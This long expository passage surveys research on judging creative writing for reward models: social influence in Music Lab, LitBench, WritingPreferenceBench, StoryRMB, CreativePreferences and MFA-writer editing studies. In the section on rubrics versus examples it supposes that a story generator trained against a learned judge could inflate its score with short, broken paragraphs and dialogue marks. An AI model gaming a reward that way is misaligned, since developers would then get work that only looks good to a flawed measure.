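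On a real forum, nobody can rerun a thread to see whether the same story would win again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to do this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, later known as Music Lab, offered 48 songs by almost unknown bands. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a site for teenagers and young adults. Those who chose to play a song had to rate it while it played, and could then download it for free.

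In each of two runs, the website assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, and about 700 to each of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero. The first run, with 7,149 people, showed the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each person. The second, with 7,192 people, showed each world's songs in a single list with the most downloaded at the top, much like replies on Reddit.

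If downloads depended only on the songs and the listeners' tastes, the eight worlds should have had roughly the same hits. Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of the downloads in every pair of worlds. A song with 5% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another counts as a difference of 3 percentage points. Some differences would arise by chance, so they made the same comparison between random halves of the independent group. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and they differed even more when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

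In both runs, downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The ordered list increased the inequality further. The songs themselves still mattered. Songs that were downloaded most often in the independent group rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and those downloaded least often rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

In the first run, each song averaged only about 17 downloads in each world, similar to the vote counts of the less popular stories in LitBench. The participants were mostly young and chose songs from a list, so the effect may not be the same size for people reading fiction. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger outside the experiment, where marketing and reviews also have an effect.

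Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that the counts affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. People may have followed the crowd in choosing what to play, but decided for themselves whether they liked it. If Reddit readers behave in the same way, each upvote may be an honest opinion, but the total still depends heavily on how many people opened the story. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers reversed the songs' apparent popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

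### What LitBench's rules can remove

The timing rule deals with the simplest advantage, more time to collect votes, but not with advantages the later story gains after it is posted. If its author has followers who upvote it within minutes, it may climb above the earlier story and be seen by more readers. The pair then satisfies the rule, and the dataset records a preference that partly reflects the author's following.

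Requiring a large gap in votes doesn't solve this problem. A gap of 50 votes is unlikely to arise by chance if readers vote independently, but a few lucky early votes can produce one if each vote makes the next more likely. In the Music Lab experiment, showing people others' choices made successful songs more successful and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. A large gap in Reddit votes is therefore weaker evidence of a strong preference than the same gap in a poll where nobody sees the others' answers.

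The harm to a reward model depends on whether this luck is related to the text. If stories rise at random, the wrong labels partly cancel out over 43,827 pairs. They limit how accurately any model can predict the votes, but a model learns little that is false from them. (Fein and colleagues do not report how often people could pick the higher-voted story, so it is hard to tell how close 78% is to that limit.) But if popular authors share a style, or if a striking first line wins quick votes from people who read no further, luck is correlated with features of the text, and the model will learn to reward those features.

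The balancing step removes the overall advantage of longer stories, but no filter changes who voted. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and say that the benchmark reflects the consensus of these groups. The ten-vote minimum also removes nearly all the stories that readers ignored or disliked so, as with the caption data, a reward model is trained on few examples of very unpopular work.

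### Trained raters instead of voters

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises LitBench for mixing up preference with popularity and timing. It offers an alternative, WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, all written by language models and labelled by 11 trained raters. The texts include stories, poems and scripts, but also advertisements, product manuals and cover letters.

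Twenty models each wrote five answers to every prompt. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Raters with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the answer was original and good enough to publish, a 2 meant it was competent but predictable, and a 1 meant it was formulaic. The researchers kept a pair of answers if at least two of three raters agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for other differences such as length.

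Four standard reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses reached 81.8%. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging taste may require such reasoning.

The evidence for that is thin. The 81.8% is one model's score in English; it scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two reward models of this type scored between 50% and 63%, and the three average about 65% across the two languages. One of the weaker two had the same developers and number of parameters as the best one, so reasoning alone cannot account for the best model's score. LLM judges that reasoned at length also had no clear advantage over the others, and on LitBench, learning to write explanations made a reward model worse. When Li and colleagues tested a larger reasoning model from the best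 model's family on LitBench, it agreed with the votes on 65% of pairs.

The low average for the four standard reward models also needs careful interpretation. One of them was built to judge mathematics. Its English scores are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. A third model scored 62.6% in English, well above what guessing would produce on 1,200 pairs.

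The texts are not closely matched for length either. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, and the medians are closer, at 962 and 792 words. LitBench controls more strictly for the overall advantage of longer texts, because its winners are shorter than the losers as often as they are longer.

### StoryAlign and the best of four

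*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced StoryRMB, a test with 1,133 sets of four stories in which a model has to find the best story in each set. GPT-4o did best among existing models, with 66.3%. This is better than it looks, because guessing would score only 25%. If the three rejected stories are equally good and a Bradley–Terry model extended to four options holds, GPT-4o's score corresponds to choosing the winner over any one rival about 86% of the time.

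Half of the eight existing reward models scored below 25%. They did particularly badly on the 509 sets in which the right answer was a story by a person and the other three were by language models. In those sets, the reward models tended to prefer the machine-written stories.

Xia and colleagues collected about 100,000 preference pairs to train a better judge, but in most of them nobody had chosen between the two stories. About 6,000 pairs are based on readership figures from Douban, a Chinese website, and count the more widely read story as the winner. In another 30,000, the winner is a story by a person and the loser is a language model's rewrite of it, for example with an ending that no longer fits. In 10,000 more, two models wrote stories but only one could see how a human author had continued, and its story counts as the winner. The researchers checked the assumptions behind the rewritten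 and continued stories on samples of just 20 pairs each. Language models produced both the stories and the labels for the remaining half of the dataset.

The researchers had first tried pairing human stories with machine-written ones and labelling the human story the winner. A reward model trained this way scored below 30%, probably because it learned to recognise superficial signs of human writing and ignored the quality of the story. With the final mixture, their StoryReward model based on Qwen3 reached 75.0%. A version based on Llama reached 61.4%, less than GPT-4o. Replacing the readership pairs with machine-labelled ones lowered the Qwen3 version's score by only 1.1 points, so the readership pairs contributed little.

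StoryReward was also useful for best-of-n sampling. Llama 3.1 wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, people ranked them, and several reward models each chose one story per premise. When StoryReward's choice was compared with another reward model's, people had ranked StoryReward's lower in less than 30% of comparisons.

### Why the scores differ

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench | StoryRMB |
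|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Forum users' stories | Machine-written texts in many genres | Machine-written stories, plus one by a person in 45% of sets |
| Source of labels | Reddit votes | Trained raters | LLM rankings and people's checks |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| LLM judges | 58–73% | 42–69% | 24–66% |
| Best model trained for the task | 78% | None | 75% |

Some of the difference comes from training. The models that scored 78% on LitBench had trained on tens of thousands of pairs chosen by the same rules as the test pairs. No model in the WritingPreferenceBench comparison had trained on labels from that benchmark's raters, so it is fairer to compare the LLM judges that had no such training on either benchmark. The larger ones still did much better on LitBench, at around 70%, than on WritingPreferenceBench.

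Judges found WritingPreferenceBench harder than LitBench, and close calls can't explain the difference. LitBench accepts a pair with 14 upvotes against 10, while WritingPreferenceBench's raters gave the preferred English texts an average of 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6. WritingPreferenceBench's screening probably explains part of the difference in difficulty, because it removed texts with obvious faults that would have helped a judge choose. The remaining texts also all came from language models that write fluently.

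The judges' taste may also differ from the raters'. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the raters on only 42% of the Chinese pairs, too low to be chance across 600 pairs, so it must have tended to prefer the texts they rejected. The raters were told to mark down writing that follows a rigid template, such as a subheading for every paragraph. Chatbots often write like that, and may also favour it when judging. Reddit's voters had no instructions, and liked twists and jokes that an LLM judge can recognise fairly easily.

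Results on StoryRMB depend heavily on who supplied the label. For sets written entirely by LLMs, four LLMs first ranked the stories. Where their rankings largely agreed, people only checked the result, and the LLMs' order stood if the checker could not decide. For the other sets, the researchers presumed the human story was best and dropped cases where a checker was unsure. Xia and colleagues tested a widely used LLM method for scoring stories on both kinds of set. It picked the labelled winner 94% of the time when LLMs wrote all four stories, and 54% of the time when a person wrote one of them.

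## CreativePreferences: votes, verdicts and prizes from seven fields

A developer who wants a model to write better stories can write down what makes a story good or train the model on stories people liked. Spangher and colleagues built CreativePreferences to measure how much of people's taste the written criteria leave out. The dataset dates from October 2026 and holds 2.8 million texts from fiction, humour, journalism, academic research, law, mathematics and programming. Its 42 prediction tasks include telling popular Reddit jokes from unpopular ones and accepted conference papers from rejected ones.

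The researchers count 317 million preference judgments in the dataset. Only about 16 million of these are separate records of a vote, review or decision. The rest are recorded only as part of totals, such as a joke's score on Reddit. The models learn from far fewer labels than either figure suggests, because each task reduces all the judgments of a text to a single yes or no. A story on r/WritingPrompts counts as preferred if its score is 10 or more, so a story that scored 10 gets the same label as one that scored 5,000. On r/Jokes, the researchers compared jokes of similar length, format and topic. They labelled the top quarter preferred and the bottom quarter not preferred, and dropped the middle half.

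### Votes, verdicts and curation

All of these are found judgments, and the dataset sorts them by who decided.

Community votes add up the reactions of many people. In fiction, they include upvotes on r/WritingPrompts and follower counts on Royal Road, a website for serialised novels. In humour, they are upvotes on r/Jokes.

In a gatekeeper verdict, a decision-maker accepts or rejects each work. The fiction verdicts include those from Kindle Scout, a programme in which authors posted excerpts from unpublished novels, readers nominated their favourites, and a publisher decided which books to take. The researchers recovered 726 of the publisher's decisions, 240 of them acceptances. The humour verdicts include moderators' removals of posts from r/Jokes and decisions about which *Saturday Night Live* sketches to cut after the dress rehearsal.

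Expert curation means picking a few winners from a pool. Each year a guest editor chooses 50 very short stories from a longlist drawn up by the magazine *Wigleaf*. For humour, the dataset has 316 weeks of the Style Invitational, a *Washington Post* contest whose editor picked a winner and runners-up from readers' entries.

The "no" labels mean different things. A story that missed Wigleaf's top 50 had reached the longlist, so an expert liked it too. A joke that a moderator removed may have been funny but against the rules. The publisher behind Kindle Scout could read the whole manuscript and see how many readers had nominated it, but the dataset has only the excerpt.

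### The case for found judgments

Spangher and colleagues argue that people learn a field's taste from its decisions. A new researcher reads the official reviewing criteria, but also notices which papers get accepted and which win prizes. Found data can also include judgments from experts who would rarely take part in a study. The researchers add that elicited judgments tend to reflect reasons people can state, because raters know someone is observing them.

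The lack of control over the comparison caused a problem with the *New Yorker* caption contest, where the researchers tried to predict which entries the editors had picked as finalists. An early test model separated finalists from other entries almost perfectly by their punctuation. The finalists came from the magazine's website and had curly quotation marks, while the other entries came from the rating site and had straight ones or none. The researchers standardised the text but still left the contest out of their main results because none of their models could see the cartoons.

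CreativePreferences contains only text, so it doesn't measure taste in pictures or music. It also covers only people who vote, edit, judge or submit work. It leaves out someone who reads stories on Reddit every night but never votes, and a writer who never sends anything out.

### Programs, criteria and examples

The researchers trained three models on the same labels, giving each different information about the texts, to find out how much of a preference written criteria can capture.

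The programs-only model receives the results of automatic checks. For code, these checks can run the software's tests, but for fiction they can only count features of the text. One program meant to measure plot structure combines a story's length, its number of paragraphs, and whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" stay about as common after the first third. A 500-word story with eight paragraphs and a steady rate of such words scores 0.77, whether or not its events make sense.

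The criteria model receives those results plus scores on written criteria. Some criteria came from a collection of 53,413 that people had published in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. Language models proposed others after examining examples that earlier versions had misjudged. For stories, the most useful criteria include deliberate contrasts of image and tone, prose that reads smoothly aloud, and small tensions that keep the reader interested. An LLM judge, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, scores each text 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion, or answers that there is no evidence. The criteria model then learns from the human labels how much weight to give each score.

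The full model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, learns from the texts themselves to predict the yes-or-no label. The researchers trained one version on the text alone and others on the text plus the criteria scores. They report whichever did best on each task, which slightly favours the full model.

CreativePreferences compares the models by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen preferred text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text that was not preferred. Suppose a model scores three popular stories 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six ways to pair a popular story with an unpopular one, the popular story scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

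AUC resembles accuracy on preference pairs, but the two texts it compares can be written for different prompts. An AUC of 0.78 on story votes is therefore not directly comparable to the 78% accuracy that Fein and colleagues reported for pairs of stories written for the same prompt.

For story upvotes, the criteria model reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Since guessing already gives 0.5, the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is:

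(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

The other 43% is the articulability gap, the part of predictable shared preference that a model can learn from examples but that written criteria do not capture. Choices that no model can predict from the text, because they came from one reader's private taste or from luck, count towards neither share.

### How much of the gap is about the stories

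The full model may have reached 0.792 partly by learning features that have little to do with good writing. The researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts the label but reflects how a text was collected, selected or presented. They looked for such features in several ways, including scrambling the words of a text. If a criterion called "pacing" still predicts votes on scrambled stories, it is measuring length or vocabulary. A language model made the final decision on whether each feature was spurious.

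For story votes, CreativePreferences lists 70 spurious features, including the number of dialogue marks and the use of short, broken paragraphs. Subtracting the part of the full model's score that these features could predict lowered the AUC from 0.792 to 0.737.

This correction may remove too much. Readers may like short, broken paragraphs, and if better stories tend to contain more dialogue, subtracting the effect of dialogue also removes some of the effect of quality. Spangher and colleagues accept this and treat 0.737 as a lower bound.

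The criteria figure can also rise. To gauge how much their search had missed, the researchers used a method ecologists use to estimate the number of undiscovered species. If a new round of searching turns up mostly familiar criteria, there are probably few left to find. For story votes, they estimated that further searching would add at most about 0.009 to the AUC. But when they added criteria found by other published methods, the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.703, a gain more than four times the estimated maximum. The method's estimate was too low on ten of the thirteen tasks where they could check it. Adding 0.009 to the improved figure gives a ceiling of 0.712.

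The share that criteria capture depends heavily on which of these figures one uses:

| | Criteria model at 0.665 | Criteria ceiling of 0.712 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model at 0.792 | 57% | 73% |
| Full model at 0.737, after the correction | 70% | 89% |

Story votes therefore show a gap under every combination, but it could be as small as a tenth of the predictable preference. The researchers applied the same correction to thirteen tasks, and in ten the full model fell to the level of the criteria model or below it. For joke votes, its score dropped from 0.747 to 0.641. The researchers regard those ten results as uninformative because the correction is so severe. That is reasonable, but it leaves story votes and academic citations as the clearest cases of a gap that remains after the correction.

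The time of posting is a bigger problem for story votes than any feature of the text. A model given only a story's posting time and position in the thread reached an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model, which uses the story's text. CreativePreferences has no timing rule like the one Fein and colleagues used. The full model isn't given the posting time, but it may pick up clues to it from the text, since a story written in ten minutes probably reads differently from one that took four hours. When the researchers accounted for timing, the gap between the full model and the criteria model shrank from 0.097 to 0.037. When they compared stories with similar positions in the posting order, it shrank by only about 30%. They call the result mixed.

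### Stories, jokes and contest winners

| Task | Kind | Programs only | With criteria | Full model | Share captured by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes, r/WritingPrompts | Votes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Followers, Royal Road | Votes | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.699 | 66% |
| Publisher's choice, Kindle Scout | Verdict | 0.612 | 0.744 | 0.792 | 84% |
| Top 50, Wigleaf | Curation | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | No gap |
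| Upvotes, r/Jokes | Votes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Removals, r/Jokes | Verdict | 0.603 | 0.904 | 0.923 | 96% |
| Winners, Style Invitational | Curation | 0.596 | 0.601 | 0.624 | 81% |

The figures are AUCs before the correction for spurious features.

Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, so they were surprised that criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in r/Jokes votes. One of the two strongest criteria was whether a joke has qualities that make people share it, which comes close to asking the LLM judge to guess the votes. The other was whether the joke sets up one reading and then reveals another, which is a real comic technique.

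The judge, Gemma, could guess the outcomes fairly well without any criteria. When asked directly, it reached an AUC of 0.724 on jokes, about the same as the criteria model. So the 85% may reflect what Gemma had already learned about popular jokes more than how well people can explain jokes. The same criteria also worked less well with a weaker judge. On a larger set of jokes, the criteria model scored 0.752 with Gemma's answers and 0.679 with Llama 3.1 8B's.

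For Wigleaf's best-of list, the criteria model did only slightly better than guessing, and the full model did no better than the criteria model. All the stories had already passed one selection, and the researchers could recover just 404 of the winners. An editor's choice of 50 stories from a good longlist may depend on personal taste that neither criteria nor examples from other years can predict.

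Moderators enforce written rules, so their removals should be easy to capture in criteria. The 96% for r/Jokes fits this, although the criteria model's score there is unstable and changes by 0.187 if one of the 55 time periods in the data is left out. For four communities devoted to books and long stories, a single criteria model fitted to all four scored 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. Separate models fitted to each community with the same criteria scored between 0.696 and 0.837. Most of the apparent articulability gap therefore came from pooling moderators who cared about different things, while the full model could infer from a post which community it belonged to.

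The same explanation fails for story votes. There, fitting a separate criteria model to each kind of prompt did not close the gap.

### Do larger crowds have taste that is harder to explain?

Across the 28 tasks with a full model, the median gap in AUC between the full model and the criteria model was 0.047 for community votes, 0.044 for verdicts and 0.022 for curation. Curated choices were the hardest to predict by any method, which left less room for a gap. Votes are still the least articulable kind when the gap is measured as a share of what is predictable.

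Preferences among academic papers were measured in three ways, which allows a comparison within one field. Criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference in a conference's choice of accepted papers for special presentation, 61% in its choice of papers to accept, and 58% in which papers other researchers later cited most. The order is as expected, but the differences are small.

The gap also grew with the number of people behind each decision, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.69). A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares and keeps changing. Members therefore follow these norms by taking part and could not write them all down.

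The correlation only weakly supports that idea. Votes involve many people and curation involves few, so counting the judges largely repeats the comparison between kinds of judgment. For votes, the count is also tied to the label, because a story with more upvotes has had more judges by definition. Other differences between the tasks fit the pattern about as well. Among the community votes, the gap was larger for longer texts, from jokes of about fifteen words to stories of about six hundred. Tasks where people judged a whole composition, such as a story or a paper, had larger gaps than tasks where they judged an answer to a question. Stories are long and complicated, which may make a crowd's taste in them hard to put into words whatever the crowd's size.

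### Choosing the best story

A difference in AUC is hard to interpret, so the researchers also took prompts that had drawn both popular and unpopular stories and had each model pick the story it rated highest for each prompt. The full model picked a popular story more often than the criteria model did, by 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 10.7). When the models picked different stories and only one of the two was popular, the full model had picked the popular one about three times out of five.

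The full model did better in 13 of the 16 tasks where such a test was possible. Best-of-n sampling involves the same kind of choice, so the result suggests that a reward model trained on examples would choose somewhat better than a rubric. But the test counts a story as popular if it got enough upvotes, and clues about posting time may have helped the full model here too.

In a further experiment, the researchers had three small language models write 18 stories for each prompt, under instructions that ranged from "write like a human" to imitating someone typing a reply on a phone. The full model and the criteria model then each ranked these stories together with the ones people had written. On average, the story the full model ranked first came around the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the story the criteria model ranked first came only around the 60th percentile of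 the full model's. A random story would average about the 50th.

Across all 7,236 machine-written stories, the criteria model gave higher scores to stories with escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave higher scores to those with rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, for example, the criteria model's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it had high marks for rising tension and payoff but none for voice. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account with no dialogue, which had high marks for voice but none for rising tension or payoff. Each model ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

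Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They argue that choosing by written criteria moves the output away from unwritten preferences. The experiment shows that the two models select for different things, but not which one selects better stories, because no reader judged them. The difference in percentiles might arise because the full model has learned most of what the criteria measure, plus other things, good or bad.

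### Is the missing part tacit knowledge?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". A typical example is an evaluator in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* who explained a choice among AI-made works by their "sense of life". Copying those words into a rubric doesn't tell an LLM judge how to recognise the quality.

Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They argue by elimination, having tried more criteria, better-worded criteria, other judges and other ways of combining the scores. None closed the gap for story votes. They also checked whether Llama might have seen popular stories during its original training. The gap was about the same for stories posted after that training ended, so memory is an unlikely explanation.

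The study's argument by elimination leaves out some alternatives. No novelist, editor or comedian wrote a rubric for it. The main judge was a mid-sized open model, and the researchers excluded reasoning models, which did not fit their scoring method. They estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031 to the criteria model's AUC, but they extrapolate from models much weaker than the strongest of late 2026. The full model is also small, and it read only about the first 1,024 tokens of each story. Its AUC was still rising as the researchers added training data, so a larger model with more data might widen the gap again.

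One of the paper's experiments counts against the idea that the missing part can't be put into words. The researchers had Gemma describe each story in 60 words, without seeing the votes or the criteria, and trained a model on the descriptions alone. It reached an AUC of 0.771, while the same kind of model trained on the full stories reached 0.802. The descriptions therefore recovered about 77% of the stories' advantage over the criteria. In a smaller trial, removing all praise and criticism from the descriptions made almost no difference, so it was their content that helped. In a sample that the researchers read, 41% of the descriptions of popular stories mentioned a comic twist or a reversal of expectations, compared with 31% of the others.

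So most of what the criteria missed can be put into words, at least one story at a time. The criteria lacked a general rule for which of these contents readers reward, and the model trained on descriptions had to learn that from the votes. Gemma may also have used some unstated judgment in choosing what to mention.

Two people who read texts with large gaps found many that were clear, surprising or new. Criteria may handle novelty badly because it depends on what else readers have seen. An LLM judge that scores one story at a time can't account for forty others that month having the same ending. The researchers tried to supply this context by giving the criteria model information about how readers had received the most similar texts. This closed 12% of the gap for story votes and 46% of the gap for academic citations.

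### Training on rubrics or on examples

Many developers now train language models with an LLM judge that scores each output against a rubric or list of principles. This is cheaper than collecting human choices, and people can read and correct the rubric. CreativePreferences suggests that such a rubric can capture most of what is predictable in votes on short jokes, but less of what is predictable in votes on stories. If the same holds in training, a story generator trained with a rubric would become good at escalation and payoff, but its training wouldn't reward a distinctive voice.

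Whether that happens is untested, because Spangher and colleagues trained models to judge but not to write, and they leave the reinforcement learning experiment to future work. A generator trained against the full model could learn to raise its score by filling its stories with short, broken paragraphs and dialogue marks. A rubric has weaknesses too, such as a judge that scores obvious twists too highly, but a developer can at least see which criterion is producing the high scores.

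The full model's learned taste may also become outdated faster than the criteria model's. The researchers trained a full model only on jokes posted up to 2018 and tested it on jokes from 2019 and 2020. Its AUC was 0.042 lower than the AUC of the model trained on all years, and its lead over the criteria model fell from 0.060 to 0.007. The criteria model performed just as well when its weights were fitted only to the earlier jokes, although its criteria came from all years.

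The researchers recommend measuring the gap before choosing a method, relying on rubrics where it is small, and leaving decisions to people where models cannot learn the missing part. For fiction, a developer could also use a rubric for the qualities that a judge scores reliably and examples for the rest. The examples would need more cleaning than the rubric, since posting time predicted votes on r/WritingPrompts better than the stories themselves did.

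## Professional writers as judges and editors

A developer can pay trained writers to judge or correct a model's work instead of collecting votes. Fein and colleagues considered expert judging too expensive for the amount of text that AI can produce. Much of the research that uses writers comes from Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University and formerly at the software company Salesforce, and several co-authors. They mainly recruited people who had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing.

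### From an edit to a preference pair

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) point out that a rater choosing between two texts produces a preference pair even if both are bad. The texts may also differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference decided the choice. The researchers therefore asked writers to edit one machine-written paragraph at a time, and treated the edited version as preferred to the original.

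Suppose a writer edits opening B of the library-book story, deleting "Time has a way of catching up with us all" and changing "its pages heavy with forgotten dreams" to "with a 1986 date stamp inside". The original and edited versions form a preference pair. They differ in only two places, whereas openings A and B had hardly a phrase in common.

The real paragraphs were responses to 1,057 questions that GPT-4o had derived from published writing, mostly fiction from *The New Yorker*. One question was what the character Becky does when she is too keyed up to be hungry. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 each answered some of the questions, with instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

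Eight writers first edited 200 paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. The researchers grouped the resulting 50 labels into seven categories, and 18 writers then used the categories to label 8,035 edits.

| Fault | Share of edits | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice or phrasing | 28% | "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | Run-on sentences, missing transitions |
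| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | Explaining what readers can infer |
| Cliché | 17% | Overused phrases and images |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, inconsistent tense | 17% together | Ornate or vague language, slips between past and present |

Clichés were common even though the instructions forbade them. The word "unspoken" alone appeared in about 15% of the machine-written paragraphs. The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers rated their work about equally.

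About three quarters of the edits replaced words, 18% deleted them and 8% inserted them. Excluding deletions, roughly 30% of the edits changed the meaning of the text, though the researchers admit that their dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. One writer replaced "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them" with the fact that the character had not told the others her boyfriend was black. The preference for the edited text therefore reflects better wording in some pairs and a better idea from the writer in others.

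### How far writers agree about faults

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two about six. Their markings overlapped by 57% on average, but by only 23% counting just the overlaps where they named the same fault. So when two writers marked the same words, they named the same fault about 40% of the time. Fault labels assigned at random, in the proportions shown above, would match about 19% of the time.

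All three writers objected to the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". The first called it a cliché and shortened it to say only that the numbers stared back. The second also called it a cliché but replaced it with an image of numbers racing upwards. The third deleted it as unnecessary. Writers seem to agree more on where a paragraph goes wrong than on why, so their taste is easier to record as edits than as a rubric.

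To check that the edits were improvements, Chakrabarty and colleagues had 12 of the 18 writers rank three versions of a paragraph: the language model's original, a writer's edit, and the model's own edit. Three writers ranked each of the 200 sets. They put the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time, with the model's edit usually in between. The model's edits ranked no higher when the researchers told it which words a writer had marked, so it could find faults well enough but was worse than the writers at repairing them.

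The judges ranked only paragraphs they had not seen before. But they had all learned the same seven categories and edited the same kind of prose themselves, so the result shows only that these writers liked one another's corrections.

### A reward model trained on 1,000 edited paragraphs

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs. They also used scores from 1 to 10 that the writers had given each paragraph before and after editing. Some writers were much harsher than others. One writer's median score for the originals was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers adjusted the scores to give every writer the same average and spread.

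The best model was trained jointly to pick the edited version from two versions of a paragraph and to predict the score of a single paragraph. Each edited paragraph supplied four training examples: the pair in both orders, and a score for each version. This model could learn the size of a difference from the writers' scores, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model has to infer it from many choices.

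The researchers tested it on 4,729 judgments from five collections. The table compares it with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

| Test pairs | Judges | Number | Reward model | o3 | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human text and a machine-written one | Experts | 1,120 | 99.8% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Long stories, human and machine-written | Experts | 144 | 80.6% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
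| Edited and unedited paragraphs | Experts | 1,206 | 72.6% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Two human texts | Experts | 300 | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers from the website LM Arena | The public | 1,959 | 51.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |

The reward model's average is 74.3% if each collection has equal weight, but 70% if each pair does. The first collection is a weak test of judging quality. The AI detector scored 100% on it, so the human text must have been the right answer every time. Without that collection, the average is 68%.

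On the edited paragraphs, o3 and GPT-4o both did worse than guessing, so they tended to prefer the versions that the writers had ranked lower. Training on edits corrected this, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting the public's choices on LM Arena was at chance, and no system in the comparison reached 60% there. The writers' taste may differ from that of the website's visitors, or the visitors may have judged the answers on other things, such as usefulness.

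Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among edited drafts, a method called best-of-n sampling. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to edit their own drafts by listing the faults, rewriting the faulty passages and inserting the new wording. For each of 100 drafts, a model produced 20 edited versions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, with 1 the best, so most of the gain came from choosing among the edits. When two versions' scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one 55% of the time. For gaps above three points, this rose to 80%.

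The study's comparison of AI with human authors is less convincing. The original training data contained only machine-written paragraphs and edits of them, so the researchers added 100 paragraphs by five prize-winning authors, scored 10 each, and 80 that MFA writers had published in literary magazines, scored 7.5 each. The researchers assigned these scores without having anyone rate the paragraphs. The retrained model gave a median of 8.9 to passages by 50 award-winning authors and between 4.8 and 6.6 to passages that various language models wrote from short prompts. But every text in its training data that a person had written from scratch had a high score, so the model may simply have learned to recognise human writing. An early version of Xia and colleagues' story judge appears to have failed in this way.

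### MFA writers and lay readers judge the same texts

A later experiment, in which people compared the work of writers and AI, had a different result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each author, three writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in a new passage of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

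The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the copy to reproduce each passage from its description. This is training by imitation and uses no preference judgments. They left the passages that the writers and models would later have to recreate out of the training data.

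The same 28 writers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and none of them judged their own work. The researchers also recruited 516 college-educated readers from the United States and Britain through Prolific to make these comparisons. In one task, participants chose the better-written passage. In the other, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. Everyone had to explain their choices in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who answered too quickly or used AI to write their explanations.

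| How often readers chose the AI passage | MFA writers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models, style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned models, quality | 58% | 70% |

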